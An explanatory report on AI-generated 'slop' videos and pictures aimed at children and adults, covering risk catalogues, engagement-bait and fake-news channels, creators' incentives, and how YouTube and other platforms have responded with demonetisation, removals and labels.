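*Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more formal catalogue of risks. It covers 605 videos from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote that had both an AI label or tag and a tag related to children. Three specialists in child education studied examples and agreed on 26 kinds of risk to preschool children, in six broad categories. Three trained annotators then labelled every video independently and discussed their disagreements.

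Two of the most common labels were "Distorted Biological Appearance" and "Body Cognition Error", which cover much of what Engelbrecht calls Fever Dream slop. Dangerous acts that a child might copy, missing safety cues, illogical events, frightening elements and a negative emotional tone were also fairly common. Discrimination, cybersecurity risks and sensitive topics were much rarer. Mi and colleagues point out that current video models are known to produce the common faults, since the models have difficulty keeping bodies and events consistent between frames.

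Like Engelbrecht's, the catalogue's videos are not a random sample of what children watch, so the frequency of each label can't be generalized to YouTube as a whole. The labels also record what specialists thought might affect a child, and no children took part.

Mi and colleagues built the collection partly to test whether software could find these faults. They scored each system from 0 to 1, deducting points for missed faults and false reports. The best existing model they tried, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.50 on the 26 detailed labels and 0.75 on the six broad categories. They also built a system that assigns different tasks to copies of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. One copy generates questions about a video, a second answers them from the pictures, a third checks whether the answers are sufficient, and a fourth writes the report. This raised the small model's score on the detailed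 labels from 0.24 to 0.45.

Newer models would probably do better, but some of the failures come from the method. The reviewer samples 64 evenly spaced frames from each video, or about one every half second in a 30-second clip. It missed a fault that appeared briefly between sampled frames. It also mistook a cartoon pig's stiff walk for abnormal behaviour. A platform that relied on such a reviewer would let some frightening moments through and penalise some harmless cartoons.

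### Mistakes and attention-holding features

These catalogues mix mistakes with features included to attract children. A misspelt state name such as "Oklolodia" makes the video worse and probably doesn't earn it more views, while a surprise egg is there because children want to see what comes out of it.

Radesky analyzed several clips for the Brookings Institution audience to show how they hold attention. In one, an ice cream cone turns into a baby animal, its pregnant mother appears, and then something explodes and scatters ice cream. Radesky pointed to the pleasure of watching a treat and a mess, the constant sparkles, and odd images that make viewers look twice, such as a vulture with a pregnant belly. In another clip, an egg rolls out of Old MacDonald's barn and bursts open in a cloud of rainbows. Makers also add trending topics, such as the Olympics, hoping to appear in more feeds.

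Some of these features may be ways of gaming the recommendation algorithm, but only if they make the video worse for the child. A surprise egg in an otherwise sensible counting song may be harmless fun. The dinosaur at the window is a clearer example of gaming, because it frightens a small child on screen and may well frighten the child watching.

It's hard to tell whether other features are mistakes or deliberate attempts to get attention. The horse with two arms and four legs is probably a generator's error, but Radesky lists it among the bizarre images that capture attention. Engelbrecht goes further and argues that slop gets views and viewing time because it disturbs children so much that they are stunned into watching. If that were generally true, makers would profit from leaving errors in, and feeds would promote the most broken videos. But nobody has compared how long children watch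 the same clip with and without the extra limbs, and JoJoFunland's results suggest that strangeness alone isn't enough.

The journalist Casey Newton, whom Landymore quotes, guessed that makers like the alphabet format because they can string short clips together and still have some coherence. An alphabetical series of 26 unrelated animals doesn't need a story, which a video model that produces a few seconds at a time is badly suited to telling.

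Garbled letters and extra legs should become rarer as video models improve, even if makers take no more care than they do now. Better models might also produce more convincing images, but they won't eliminate the attention-holding features, because the makers want them.

### What researchers infer about harm

Specialists who worry about these videos rely mostly on earlier research on children's media. Radesky says many studies link high-quality educational programmes with better language skills, and lower-quality viewing with a higher risk of behavioural and sleep problems. Small children have weak control over their attention, so anything flashy and new attracts them. Radesky calls the resulting engagement shallow, because a child can stare at a screen without following or learning anything.

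According to Lajka, experts say that small children learn best from stories with a clear beginning, middle and end, characters they can become attached to, and scenes that resemble their own lives. *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, an animated series that child development experts help to write, tells two short stories per episode, repeats its lessons in song and leaves long pauses for children to respond. A 30-second clip is too short to do all this. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, said that short videos move too fast for children under five, though few studies have examined how such videos affect them.

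Barr also discussed a popular kind of AI clip in which realistic animals dive into swimming pools. The animal and the pool could each be real, but they don't belong together, so a small child has to work to make sense of the scene. Barr doubted that a child would learn about giraffes, swimming or the letter G from such a clip. McCall Booth, also at Georgetown, suggested that children who get used to realistic but impossible scenes may find it harder to recognise fakes later.

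All of this is plausible, but the link between viewing quality and children's development is a correlation. Radesky's laboratory has found that regular YouTube viewers are more likely to come from lower-income families and families without good childcare. Money worries and lack of good childcare could affect a child's sleep and behaviour whatever the child watches. Researchers can adjust for such differences, but rarely for all of them.

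The harm AI videos add also depends on what they replace. *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* cites a 2025 analysis by Bonus and colleagues in which only a third of the YouTube videos had any educational content, most of it shallow, and three-quarters of the children had seen at least one video with problematic content. A toddler may lose very little by watching an AI alphabet clip instead of another shallow video, but loses more if the clip replaces *Daniel Tiger* or sleep.

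The case for harm is strongest for videos that show dangerous acts, because small children copy what they see. Whole grapes can choke a baby, and honey can give one botulism. These risks are the same whether or not the video was made with AI, but neither the Times nor Sullivan reported a child who had been hurt by copying one of these videos.

The case that wrong facts harm children is weaker. Engelbrecht told Sullivan that inconsistent lessons delay learning, because a child who hears that red is blue has to sort out the confusion before moving on. That seems right for a child who gets most of their lessons from such videos, but a child who sees one bad alphabet clip and hundreds of correct letters elsewhere would probably recover quickly. No one has measured how many bad videos it takes to delay learning.

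Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, told Sullivan that these videos would result in "brain stunt" in small children, with the brain wired "in incorrect ways". Her premise that early experience shapes the brain is well established, but it applies to every experience and doesn't show that these videos have a lasting effect.

None of these specialists described a study testing AI videos on children. Radesky said in July 2026 that her group had not yet examined whether children in lower-income families watch more AI-generated content, though she thought it highly likely. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein, quoted by Landymore, thought the videos might be harmful but said "we need more data". The American Academy of Pediatrics already advises parents to avoid AI-generated videos for young children. This is a reasonable precaution, since a parent gives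 up very little by choosing something else.

### The "cognitive decline" headlines

In August 2026 a much stronger claim spread widely. The headline of Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026) attributed it to a study, but the source was an essay on the website of the Global Network on Extremism and Technology by three researchers at ITSTIME, an Italian centre that studies terrorism and security.

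*Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026), an essay about TikTok, describes AI videos in which cute cartoon fruit and vegetables mutilate and kill each other. In one, a carrot blows up a potato after an opening that resembles an Islamic State propaganda video. In another, a "Carrot Khalifah" promises his army that "the Carrot State will rise again". One account that posted such videos referred to a neo-Nazi group in its profile. The essay does not specifically discuss toddlers. The researchers found the videos through online monitoring and do not report how many they watched or how many were violent.

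The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’* compared the essay with the headlines and found that the essay had no experiment, cognitive tests, sample of children or control group. The essay uses "brain rot" as slang for the effects of watching too much fast, overstimulating media, not as a diagnosis. The Next Web thought the evidence could support, at most, the conclusion that a worrying trend exists and deserves proper study.

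The Next Web slightly overstated the researchers' caution when it said they wrote in the conditional throughout. They do write that the clips "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting to emulate", but Pugnana also states as fact that such videos normalise violent narratives and push users towards more extreme material, without having followed any users. The essay is decent evidence that people use cute AI characters to get gore and extremist imagery past TikTok's moderators, but it provides no evidence of cognitive decline or of anyone becoming violent.

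### What the makers say

Most makers of AI videos for children are anonymous and give no contact details, but Syeda Jaria Hassan, who runs the channel Suno Kids TV from Sargodha in Pakistan, spoke to the Times. Hassan used to teach children aged four to eight at a Montessori school. She taught herself to make animated animals and sing-along songs with AI tools, including Google's Whisk and Runway, and now makes videos full-time. When the Times asked whether the visual effects might distract children, she replied that television and other children's channels on YouTube also rely heavily on them, and that she was following a model that had been around for years.

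She has a point, and some critics agree with much of it. Surprise eggs and toy unboxing were popular on YouTube before AI video, and Radesky describes them as common features of the platform. In its open letter about AI slop, Fairplay complains of loud voices, bright colours and fast pacing, which Tubefilter noted are common well beyond AI videos. Franz, who works for Fairplay, told Fortune that AI videos were "really just an escalation" of problems YouTube already had with children. Engelbrecht joked that slop had parents saying CoComelon wasn't so bad.

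Hassan's argument is a good reply to anyone who objects to bright effects only when AI makes them. It doesn't show that the effects are good for children, since the older channels may also be doing harm. It also applies only to the features that hold children's attention. A maker can't defend misspelling Connecticut or showing babies eating honey by pointing to television, because conventional children's programmes don't usually do either.

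David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, told the Brookings Institution webinar that the important difference was whether a video was designed around children's development or around algorithms, rather than whether it was made with AI. At PBS Kids, producers tested unfinished programmes with children and changed whatever confused or bored them. Engelbrecht, who makes educational videos with AI herself, wants a person to check every frame for accuracy and safety before a video goes up. A former teacher like Hassan could do that with a few videos a week. At JoJoFunland's rate of 50 videos a day, someone working an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes to check and correct each.

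## AI-generated engagement bait for adults on Facebook and YouTube

Adults have given AI-generated engagement bait enormous numbers of views, even though they can notice a mistake, close a video or complain about it. Those abilities should make their clicks and watch time better evidence of a video's value than a three-year-old's. The first large case of such bait was a wave of still pictures on Facebook in 2023 and 2024.

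### AI pictures on Facebook, 2023–24

A typical picture showed a child or an old woman beside a cake or a wood carving, with a caption such as "Made it with my own hands". Neither the person nor the object existed. Posts with one version of the caption about a first cake drew more than a million interactions in about three months. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook Pages (public profiles for entities such as businesses and bands) that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images.

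The researchers found the Pages by searching for repeated captions, tracing links between Pages that seemed to share owners, following up on users' complaints and noting what Facebook recommended to them. They judged by eye whether images were AI-generated, looking for errors such as a third hand and for long runs of pictures in the same style.

The median Page had 81,000 followers, but a picture of a kitchen from a former cooking Page got 40 million views and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. Facebook's owner, Meta, reported that recommended posts from sources the user had no connection to, including posts that didn't involve AI, made up 24% of feed views that quarter, up from 8% in mid-2021. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the feed spread the AI pictures because they drew so many reactions.

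The owners wanted different things from this attention. Spam Pages used the first comment to link to websites full of advertisements. Scam Pages pretended to sell the objects in the pictures, or used fake profiles to ask commenters for personal information. Other Pages gathered followers for purposes the researchers couldn't determine. Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names, often from something unrelated, and some owners had stolen their Pages. "Life Nature" had belonged to a touring band with about 9,400 followers.

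This method relies on visible errors and copied captions, so it tends to find careless makers, and the 125 Pages aren't a representative sample of AI pictures on Facebook. The study also ended in spring 2024, before cheap generators made it easy to do the same thing with video.

### What Facebook paid

Makers could also earn money without sending anyone to another website, because Facebook paid some of them for popular posts. Its invitation-only Performance bonus covered photos and text as well as video. The bonus was available in India before February 2024, when Meta removed the monthly limit on earnings and opened it to selected creators in ten more countries, including the Philippines, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Meta's *Helping creators earn from more types of content* (2024).

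404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* describes a Hindi tutorial in which Gyan Abhishek shows viewers an AI picture of a starving man covered in insects. He says that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes and that this picture must have earned $100 from 700 likes, although at his own rate it would have earned $70. His figures, like those in other tutorials, are weak evidence of actual earnings. His other advice makes more commercial sense. He points to a Page that shows AI houses shaped like animals and draws most of its visitors from the United States, where advertisers pay more per view.

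Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, which summarises the same investigation, reports that one maker showed an interviewer earnings of $431 from a picture of a train made of leaves. The interviewer replied that people didn't make that much in a month. Other posts earned a few cents. Makers in Pakistan, India, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia posted dozens of images a day in the hope of a hit.

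In October 2024 Meta began merging the bonus with two advertising schemes for video, according to its *Monetize More Content with Facebook’s New Streamlined Program* (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025 Meta had invited a million creators to the combined programme, Facebook Content Monetization. The old bonus closed on 31 August 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *Facebook ends Reels Bonus program but offers new monetisation options*. The replacement also covers photos and text, and still pays creators according to proxies, namely engagement, views and plays.

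### From pictures to video

404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* describes an Instagram video with 362 million views in which a strange creature in a shopping mall turns into a spider and then a nightmarish giraffe. The article compares makers of such videos to a hacker who tries every possible PIN until one works. The comparison fits the economics of posting many cheap clips and hoping for a hit. Unlike a PIN, however, what works changes as viewers get bored and other makers copy it, so a video maker has to keep looking.

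*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI imagery appeared in TikTok and Instagram search results. In June 2025, the team set up new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland and searched for 13 hashtags, such as #trump, #history and #health. Two people independently checked the top 30 results of each search by eye. The team chose searches over feeds because feeds depend heavily on what a user has already watched.

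About a quarter of the TikTok search results contained AI imagery. On Instagram, the team found only 13 different posts that did. The team chose some subjects because AI images about them had already gone viral, so the TikTok figure may be higher than it would be for ordinary searches. It also doesn't measure how much AI imagery appears in people's feeds.

Of the 140 different AI videos on TikTok, 121 came from what Stanusch and colleagues call "Agentic AI Accounts", meaning accounts whose ten latest posts all consisted of AI imagery. Only nine came from accounts that mostly posted ordinary material, which is good evidence that specialists make most of these videos. These figures don't show how much of the work the specialists had automated, because a person who made and posted every video by hand would qualify despite the word "agentic".

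On Facebook, makers used video for the same kind of sentimental appeal as the earlier still pictures, such as one from 2024 of a disabled veteran with both prosthetic legs in a single boot. Wilkins (2026), in *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops*, describes videos posted while the United States was at war with Iran, in which AI-generated American soldiers talk to the camera from war zones. One soldier begins with "Wait, don't scroll" and asks viewers to remember him if he never comes home. The account that posted that video, "America's Honor", had more than 113,000 followers in October 2026 after about three months of posting.

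### Invented news

DFRLab, a group that investigates online manipulation, published *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* in July 2025. It described YouTube channels that drew more than five million views before YouTube removed them. In March 2026, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* described a much larger network of 26 channels that posed as news outlets in English and Russian. The channels used AI for scripts, voices and pictures, and five had AI presenters behind news desks. One channel's video descriptions still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits.

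The channels mixed real news with invented events. A video from January 2026, for example, falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port in Mykolaiv, Ukraine.

The nearly two billion views are the channels' lifetime total, and one channel accounts for more than a billion of them. Individual videos drew anywhere from single digits to millions of views. The oldest channel dates from 2007, and DFRLab thinks the older ones probably switched to mass-produced content in 2025. The total includes any views from before the switch, so the AI war news may have drawn far fewer. The same caution applies to the publication Indicator's count of over 1.7 billion views across 24 YouTube channels of mainly AI-generated legal, courtroom and police videos.

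In August 2026 the news site Semafor reported on AI-made videos about businesses fleeing US states run by Democrats. One false story said that Ford and GM were closing plants in California, where neither company had operated a factory for decades. The channel New York Reports presented the closure of a Wells Fargo branch in Iowa and an office opening in Florida as the bank leaving California. That video had nearly 300,000 views, though many similar accounts attracted little attention. In January President Trump had posted two clips from another such channel, which falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California.

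A month later, *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) described about a dozen related channels whose videos had drawn over 45 million views. Paid actors read nearly identical scripts that appeared to come from language models. One video had a misleading title, a clear trick for gaming recommendations. In the title, New York's mayor was panicking over hotel closures, but the video did not make that claim and even made the opposite one.

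Tani traced several channels to a company called Virelox through an internal dashboard that labelled them "anti-Dem". Its founder, Caleb Chan, said it was an independent publisher with a team of more than 50 people. He later described his motives as political rather than commercial, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*. One of the company's advertisements offered presenters $26 per video, a rate so low that a producer who uses software to write scripts has little need for a video generator.

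### Copying, varying and moving on

Many of these makers copied a format that had just done well, posted variations until views fell, and then tried another theme. In *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich By Exploiting Disasters*, the journalist Dexter Thomas followed a clear example, FutureRiderUS, an Instagram account whose AI videos of futuristic motorcycle rides usually got 20,000 to 30,000 views.

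When fires broke out in Los Angeles in January 2025, fake images of a burning Hollywood sign spread online. The account posted its own version the next day and got a million views. Its next video, of firefighters rescuing baby animals, got 23 million. The account posted more rescue videos, and when views slowed, it dropped the firefighters and showed animals running from the flames. Its most popular posts from one roughly 24-hour period reached about 94 million views.

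On 14 January, while the fires were still burning, the account posted a video about Gaza as talk of a ceasefire spread. The video had fewer than 10,000 views after nearly a day, and a few hours later the account posted one of a bear eating honey.

Influencers told Thomas that Instagram paid around $100 to $120 per million views. At that rate, the 94 million views would be worth between $9,400 and $11,300, though Thomas had no record of what the account received. The account also sold a $19.99 course with instructions to find a trend, generate a similar video, add music and repeat this several times a day.

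DiResta and Goldstein saw pages change subjects in the same way with still images, posting a few dozen snow carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then plates of sushi. The channels DFRLab studied switched together from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine, and some later switched to Iran. DFRLab interprets these changes as tests of which subjects drew the most engagement. That is plausible, but real news organisations also change subjects in response to events.

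The change of sides by an actor known as Felmon is harder to explain by events. He presented a channel that attacked Trump until it stopped posting in May 2026, when fewer of its videos were becoming popular. A few weeks later, he appeared on New York Reports, attacking Democrats. Chan denied any connection with that channel.

These cycles can be much faster than earlier ones. Davey Orgill, the father who copied the superhero skits before Elsagate, had his hit three weeks after ordering costumes. FutureRiderUS joined a trend within a day. Its course advised spending no more than 30 minutes on a video and included a recording of the whole process taking seven minutes. Making a video now takes less time than finding out how it performed, and at those speeds one person could make 16 to 68 videos in an eight-hour day.

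The comparison isn't exact, because Orgill was starting a new channel and filming real people. Some people could also respond to the news quickly without AI. DiResta and Goldstein recall the Macedonian teenagers who earned advertising money from fake news articles during the 2016 US election. But a studio animating firefighters by hand would probably have finished after interest in the fires had faded. Generated video has made it practical to cover breaking news for people who previously couldn't produce pictures fast enough.

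New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026) describes clusters of near-identical channels, many focused on the Philippines, that each posted only two or three videos a day. Someone who runs many channels can try several variations at once without posting very often on any of them.

### Who is engaging, and why

High view counts for AI-generated cakes and soldiers do not by themselves prove that engagement has failed as a proxy for what viewers value, because that depends on who responded and why.

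Some people know that the content is artificial and like it anyway. Many of the AI results that Stanusch and colleagues found for #trump and #zelensky were satire, such as politicians shown as toddlers, which few adults would mistake for real footage. TikTok users shared AI videos about 1.15 times as often as other videos, whether or not the AI videos were labeled. Thomas also noticed commenters who had believed in the fire rescues and were annoyed to learn they were fake, but said they still appreciated seeing heroic firefighters. When viewers like these watch a video for a long time or share it, that may be a good sign that they value it.

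*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports a similar result for the professional network LinkedIn. It compared each author's posts and found that those written or edited with AI drew more comments and reactions. This accounts for differences in authors' popularity, but authors may use AI for the posts they care about most. The study also looked at text rather than video, and people may judge the two differently.

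Other viewers are deceived. DiResta and Goldstein saw people congratulate an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting, and Thomas thought that many commenters believed the fire videos. None of these investigations measured how many viewers were fooled, and the comments come only from viewers who chose to write them.

If labels reduced engagement with AI videos, that would be better evidence that some of the videos' popularity depends on viewers not knowing they are AI-generated. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok, but some creators had disclosed AI only in a hashtag that was hidden until viewers expanded the description. Earlier research cited in the LinkedIn study found that labels on TikTok did reduce engagement.

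The harm from deception also varies. Admiring a cake that doesn't exist does very little harm, but someone who tries to buy a carving from a scam Page may lose money. The proxy fails most clearly with invented news. A person who watches ten minutes of video about a factory closing presumably wants to know what happened, but comes away believing something false.

Some of the engagement may be fake. After it was renamed, "Life Nature" gained about 300,000 followers in a week, which DiResta and Goldstein considered suspicious. Li and Banks point to concerns that coordinated bots inflate engagement, but don't estimate by how much. Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, judged that the commenters on the paid actors' channels were probably mostly real, though it couldn't rule out a fake network too sophisticated for it to detect. Li and Banks also quote a Facebook executive, Jagjit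 Chawla, who said that Facebook treats AI slop like content made by people.

Real people also interact with posts they don't want to see. Some Facebook users posted scam warnings under the AI pictures, and each warning added to the comment count. DiResta and Goldstein engaged with AI images for several days for their research, and Facebook then began recommending more of them, including some on unrelated themes.

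## How platforms change payment, labels and ranking in response

A platform that wants less AI slop in its feeds can stop paying for it, delete it, label it or recommend it less often. YouTube has tried all four since 2025. In January 2026 its chief executive, Neal Mohan, said fighting slop was a top priority for the year and promised to support good AI videos, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026).

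### Refusing to pay

YouTube already had a rule against paying channels for repetitive videos. On 15 July 2025 it renamed the rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos, which YouTube said had never qualified for payment. The rule applies to videos that seem to come from a template and vary little from one to the next, and to anything easy to repeat at scale. One example is AI content made from generic templates without the creator's own insights.

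YouTube expects creators to make monetized videos for viewers' enjoyment or education, not solely to get views. Reviewers can't observe a creator's motives, so they check the channel's main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, the videos with the most watch time, and the titles and descriptions. If they find a violation, YouTube can stop monetization for the whole channel.

This rule mainly tests variety, which is easy to produce with generative AI. A creator who gives every nursery rhyme a new animal, tune and setting has a varied channel, even if none of the videos is worth watching.

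YouTube's separate principles for children's videos come closer to the goal. They count against videos that promise to teach colours or numbers but show incorrect information, put familiar characters in risky situations, or make no sense, which YouTube says often results from mass production or "autogeneration". These criteria cover much of the slop Engelbrecht collected, however it was made. Videos that break the principles may earn little or nothing from advertisements, and channels that specialise in them may lose their place in the Partner Program. However, the principles apply only to videos that their makers have marked as made for children.

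According to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026), YouTube renamed the general rule again in July 2026, to "generic or repetitive content", and described three categories. One covers templates and repetition, as before. Another covers "unsatisfying or off-putting" videos, such as a series about animals in exaggerated distress, unrelated AI clips strung together to shock people, or a realistic fake of a celebrity's death. The third covers AI characters that pose as human experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics.

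The new wording of YouTube's monetization rules took effect on 16 July, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). But Net Influencer reported that Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said it only explained existing policy in more detail. In that case, it would reduce slop only if some makers had misunderstood the old wording or reviewers now apply the rule more often.

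### How many hits have to lose payment

In the earlier lottery example, occasional hits brought a maker's average income to $3 a clip. If YouTube refuses to pay for some of the hits, the average falls in proportion. The table shows what share of hits YouTube would have to leave unpaid before the maker stops making a profit.

| Cost of a clip | Share of hits that must go unpaid |
|---|---|
| $2.10 | 30% |
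| $1.50 | 50% |
| $0.69 | 77% |
| $0.40 | 87% |
| Free | 100% |

As generation gets cheaper, YouTube has to catch more of the mass-produced videos that become hits to make the business unprofitable. Wrongly denying payment costs the most to people who spend a lot on each video. A careful maker who spends $32 on a video and expects to earn $35 would lose money on average if the risk of wrongly losing payment were above about 9%.

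Refusing to pay creators gives them less reason to post but leaves their videos online. A clip that would have earned $300 from six million views can still get those views. Since 2020, YouTube's terms have also let it run advertisements on unpaid channels outside its Partner Program and keep all the revenue.

Some makers don't depend on YouTube's payments. They may sell courses, post the same clips on Facebook or, like the founder of Virelox, describe their motives as political. YouTube doesn't pay new channels until they qualify, so the rule affects them only through what they hope to earn later. The rule does have some retroactive effect, because YouTube can delay payments for up to 90 days and cancel earnings it hasn't yet paid out.

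### AI music and the shared pool

On 4 December 2026 YouTube announced that fully AI-generated music would no longer earn a share of subscription revenue (Flynn, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, 2026). The tracks can still earn advertising money if they meet the other payment rules, according to Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026).

Subscription revenue goes into a shared pool. If the pool holds $1,000 and AI tracks get 5% of the streams, human musicians receive $950 between them. Excluding the AI tracks gives them the other $50. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, told the Financial Times that an influx of "low-effort music" was taking money from human artists, but that the financial effect so far wasn't significant (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*). Music executives had lobbied for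 the change for months.

Advertising revenue from Shorts goes into a shared pool, so an AI Short takes money from other creators much as an AI song does on a subscription service. The December change doesn't affect that pool. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* argues that YouTube has less reason to act than a subscription service because an extra video on an advertising platform doesn't take money from other creators, but that isn't true of Shorts.

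Under YouTube's instructions for music companies, a track that comes entirely from a generator counts as fully generated even if someone refined it over many prompts, according to GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026). A track with the artist's own singing over generated strings counts as partly generated and remains eligible for subscription payouts. A song performed by people also remains eligible if its video is AI-generated. An AI cartoon set to a nursery rhyme that a person sang would therefore still qualify, and a producer could try to keep a generated song eligible by having a person perform one part of it.

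Other services have gone further. Flynn reported that Tidal announced a ban on fully AI-generated music from 9 December and that Deezer excludes such tracks from its recommendations. Diab said YouTube was reluctant to remove entire categories that might find an audience.

### Removal after billions of views

In January 2026 the video software company Kapwing found that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels had disappeared or lost all their videos. Net Influencer reported that 11 had been deleted and five were empty. The 16 channels had a total of 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) reported at least 18 affected channels. According to OutlierKit, which sells tools to creators, a YouTube spokesperson said the channels had broken rules against spam and deception.

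Kapwing estimated that the 16 channels earned about $9.8 million a year, using the midpoints of ranges from the statistics site Social Blade. Even if all 4.7 billion of the channels' views had come in one year, they would have had to earn about $2 per thousand views. That rate is plausible for long videos but far too high for Shorts. At five cents per thousand views, the channels would have earned about $236,000 in total.

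The removals covered a small share of AI slop views. An earlier Kapwing study found 278 channels that posted only AI slop and had a combined 63 billion views, according to Search Engine Journal. The 16 channels' views equal about 7% of that, though the two lists may not match exactly. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel with two billion views, still had more than 400 videos online after the removals, according to Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough on “AI slop”*.

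Several other removals also came late or followed outside attention:

- In 2025 YouTube removed a channel of AI videos of women being shot after the news site that found it asked for comment, according to 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot*. The channel had drawn 175,000 views, and a watermark showed that the videos came from Google's own Veo.
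- YouTube suspended most of the fake Canadian news channels that DFRLab had identified while the investigation was still under way.
- In December 2025 it closed two channels of fake AI film trailers, which had about a billion views, according to OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025).
- After the New York Times investigation of children's videos in February 2026, YouTube removed videos that broke its child safety rules, as Gioino (2026), in *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids*, reported. Rachel Franz of Fairplay called this a "Band-Aid approach" that depends on which channels get press coverage.

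A channel can still be profitable if the platform removes it late, so how quickly platforms remove channels matters more for deterrence than whether they eventually do. Suppose a channel costs $200 a month to run, takes three months to qualify for payment and then earns $1,000 a month (these numbers are invented). If YouTube deletes it after a year, the maker has made a profit of $6,600 and knows which formats work. Deletion after two months would leave the maker with a $400 loss.

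Unlike refusing payment, deleting a channel ends its views and takes away an audience that the maker may find hard to rebuild. YouTube also forbids people whose channels it has terminated from starting new ones, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them.

Google researchers have described a system for detecting and closing mass-produced YouTube channels, according to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*. One part looks for scripts built on the same template and for channels that post faster than a person could. Another groups accounts that seem to share software or infrastructure. When enough accounts in a group use the same template, the system closes them all. The researchers report that it terminated 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months. Google hasn't confirmed that YouTube uses it.

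Such a system makes it riskier to run many near-identical channels. Makers can respond by using different tools, accounts and scripts for each channel, which takes more work.

### Labels that leave out cartoons

Since 2024, YouTube has labelled videos whose creators disclose that they used AI. Creators have to disclose photorealistic AI content, but YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* exempts unrealistic scenes, such as someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. It also exempts AI help with scripts, titles and thumbnails. A creator can therefore use AI to generate the pictures and lyrics of a toddler's cartoon without disclosing either.

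Under the current rule, creators must disclose AI-generated music if it is the main focus of the video, which should cover many nursery rhymes. But labels on animated videos may appear only in the expanded description, which parents have to open.

The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to stop people from mistaking fake footage for real, since few adults would be fooled by a singing bus. But parents want to know whether anyone checked that the bus stops at the red light, and they couldn't learn that from an AI label either.

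In May 2026 YouTube began automatically labeling videos in which it detects significant photorealistic AI content if the creator hasn't said whether they used AI, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. It also made labels on photorealistic videos more prominent, placing them over the picture on Shorts and directly below the player on long videos. Creators can reverse a mistaken label unless the video was made with YouTube's own tools or contains metadata identifying it as fully AI-generated. A label alone doesn't affect recommendations or pay, so it reduces a creator's income only if it puts viewers off.

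### How often platforms apply labels

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested labelling on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They based the audit on EU law, under which large platforms should consider prominent labels for deepfakes, or realistic generated or manipulated content that people could mistake for the truth.

One test used 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, made with ten popular AI tools and uploaded from empty accounts. YouTube received only the eight videos. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok ten of 17, X seven of 17 and YouTube five of eight. YouTube did not label the videos from Grok, Kling and OpenAI.

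Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of their AI origin, so the platforms could have identified most of them by checking consistently for these signs. Platforms also removed most of the signs after upload, which makes it harder for another platform to recognise a copy as AI-generated.

The researchers then collected 10,722 public posts by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and for terms about AI itself. At least two people examined each post in a random sample of 500. Among the 400 sampled posts from searches on risky subjects, they found 43 deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47% because of chance alone. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

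The searches weren't designed to represent everything on the platforms, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. They found that platforms apply a larger share of the labels themselves than in earlier audits. The share of YouTube videos with labels rose sharply for uploads after June 2026, which may reflect the new detection system.

None of this covers how children's cartoons are labelled. The EU guidelines that the researchers used generally don't count content that defies the laws of nature as a deepfake, so they probably wouldn't cover a cow with five legs. YouTube's disclosure rule doesn't cover it either.

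### Asking viewers about slop

On 17 March 2026 YouTube began asking some viewers "Does this feel like AI slop?", according to Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* (2026). Viewers could answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Some users suspected that Google wanted the answers to train its own video generators. Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop* described the survey as an addition to YouTube's existing detection methods.

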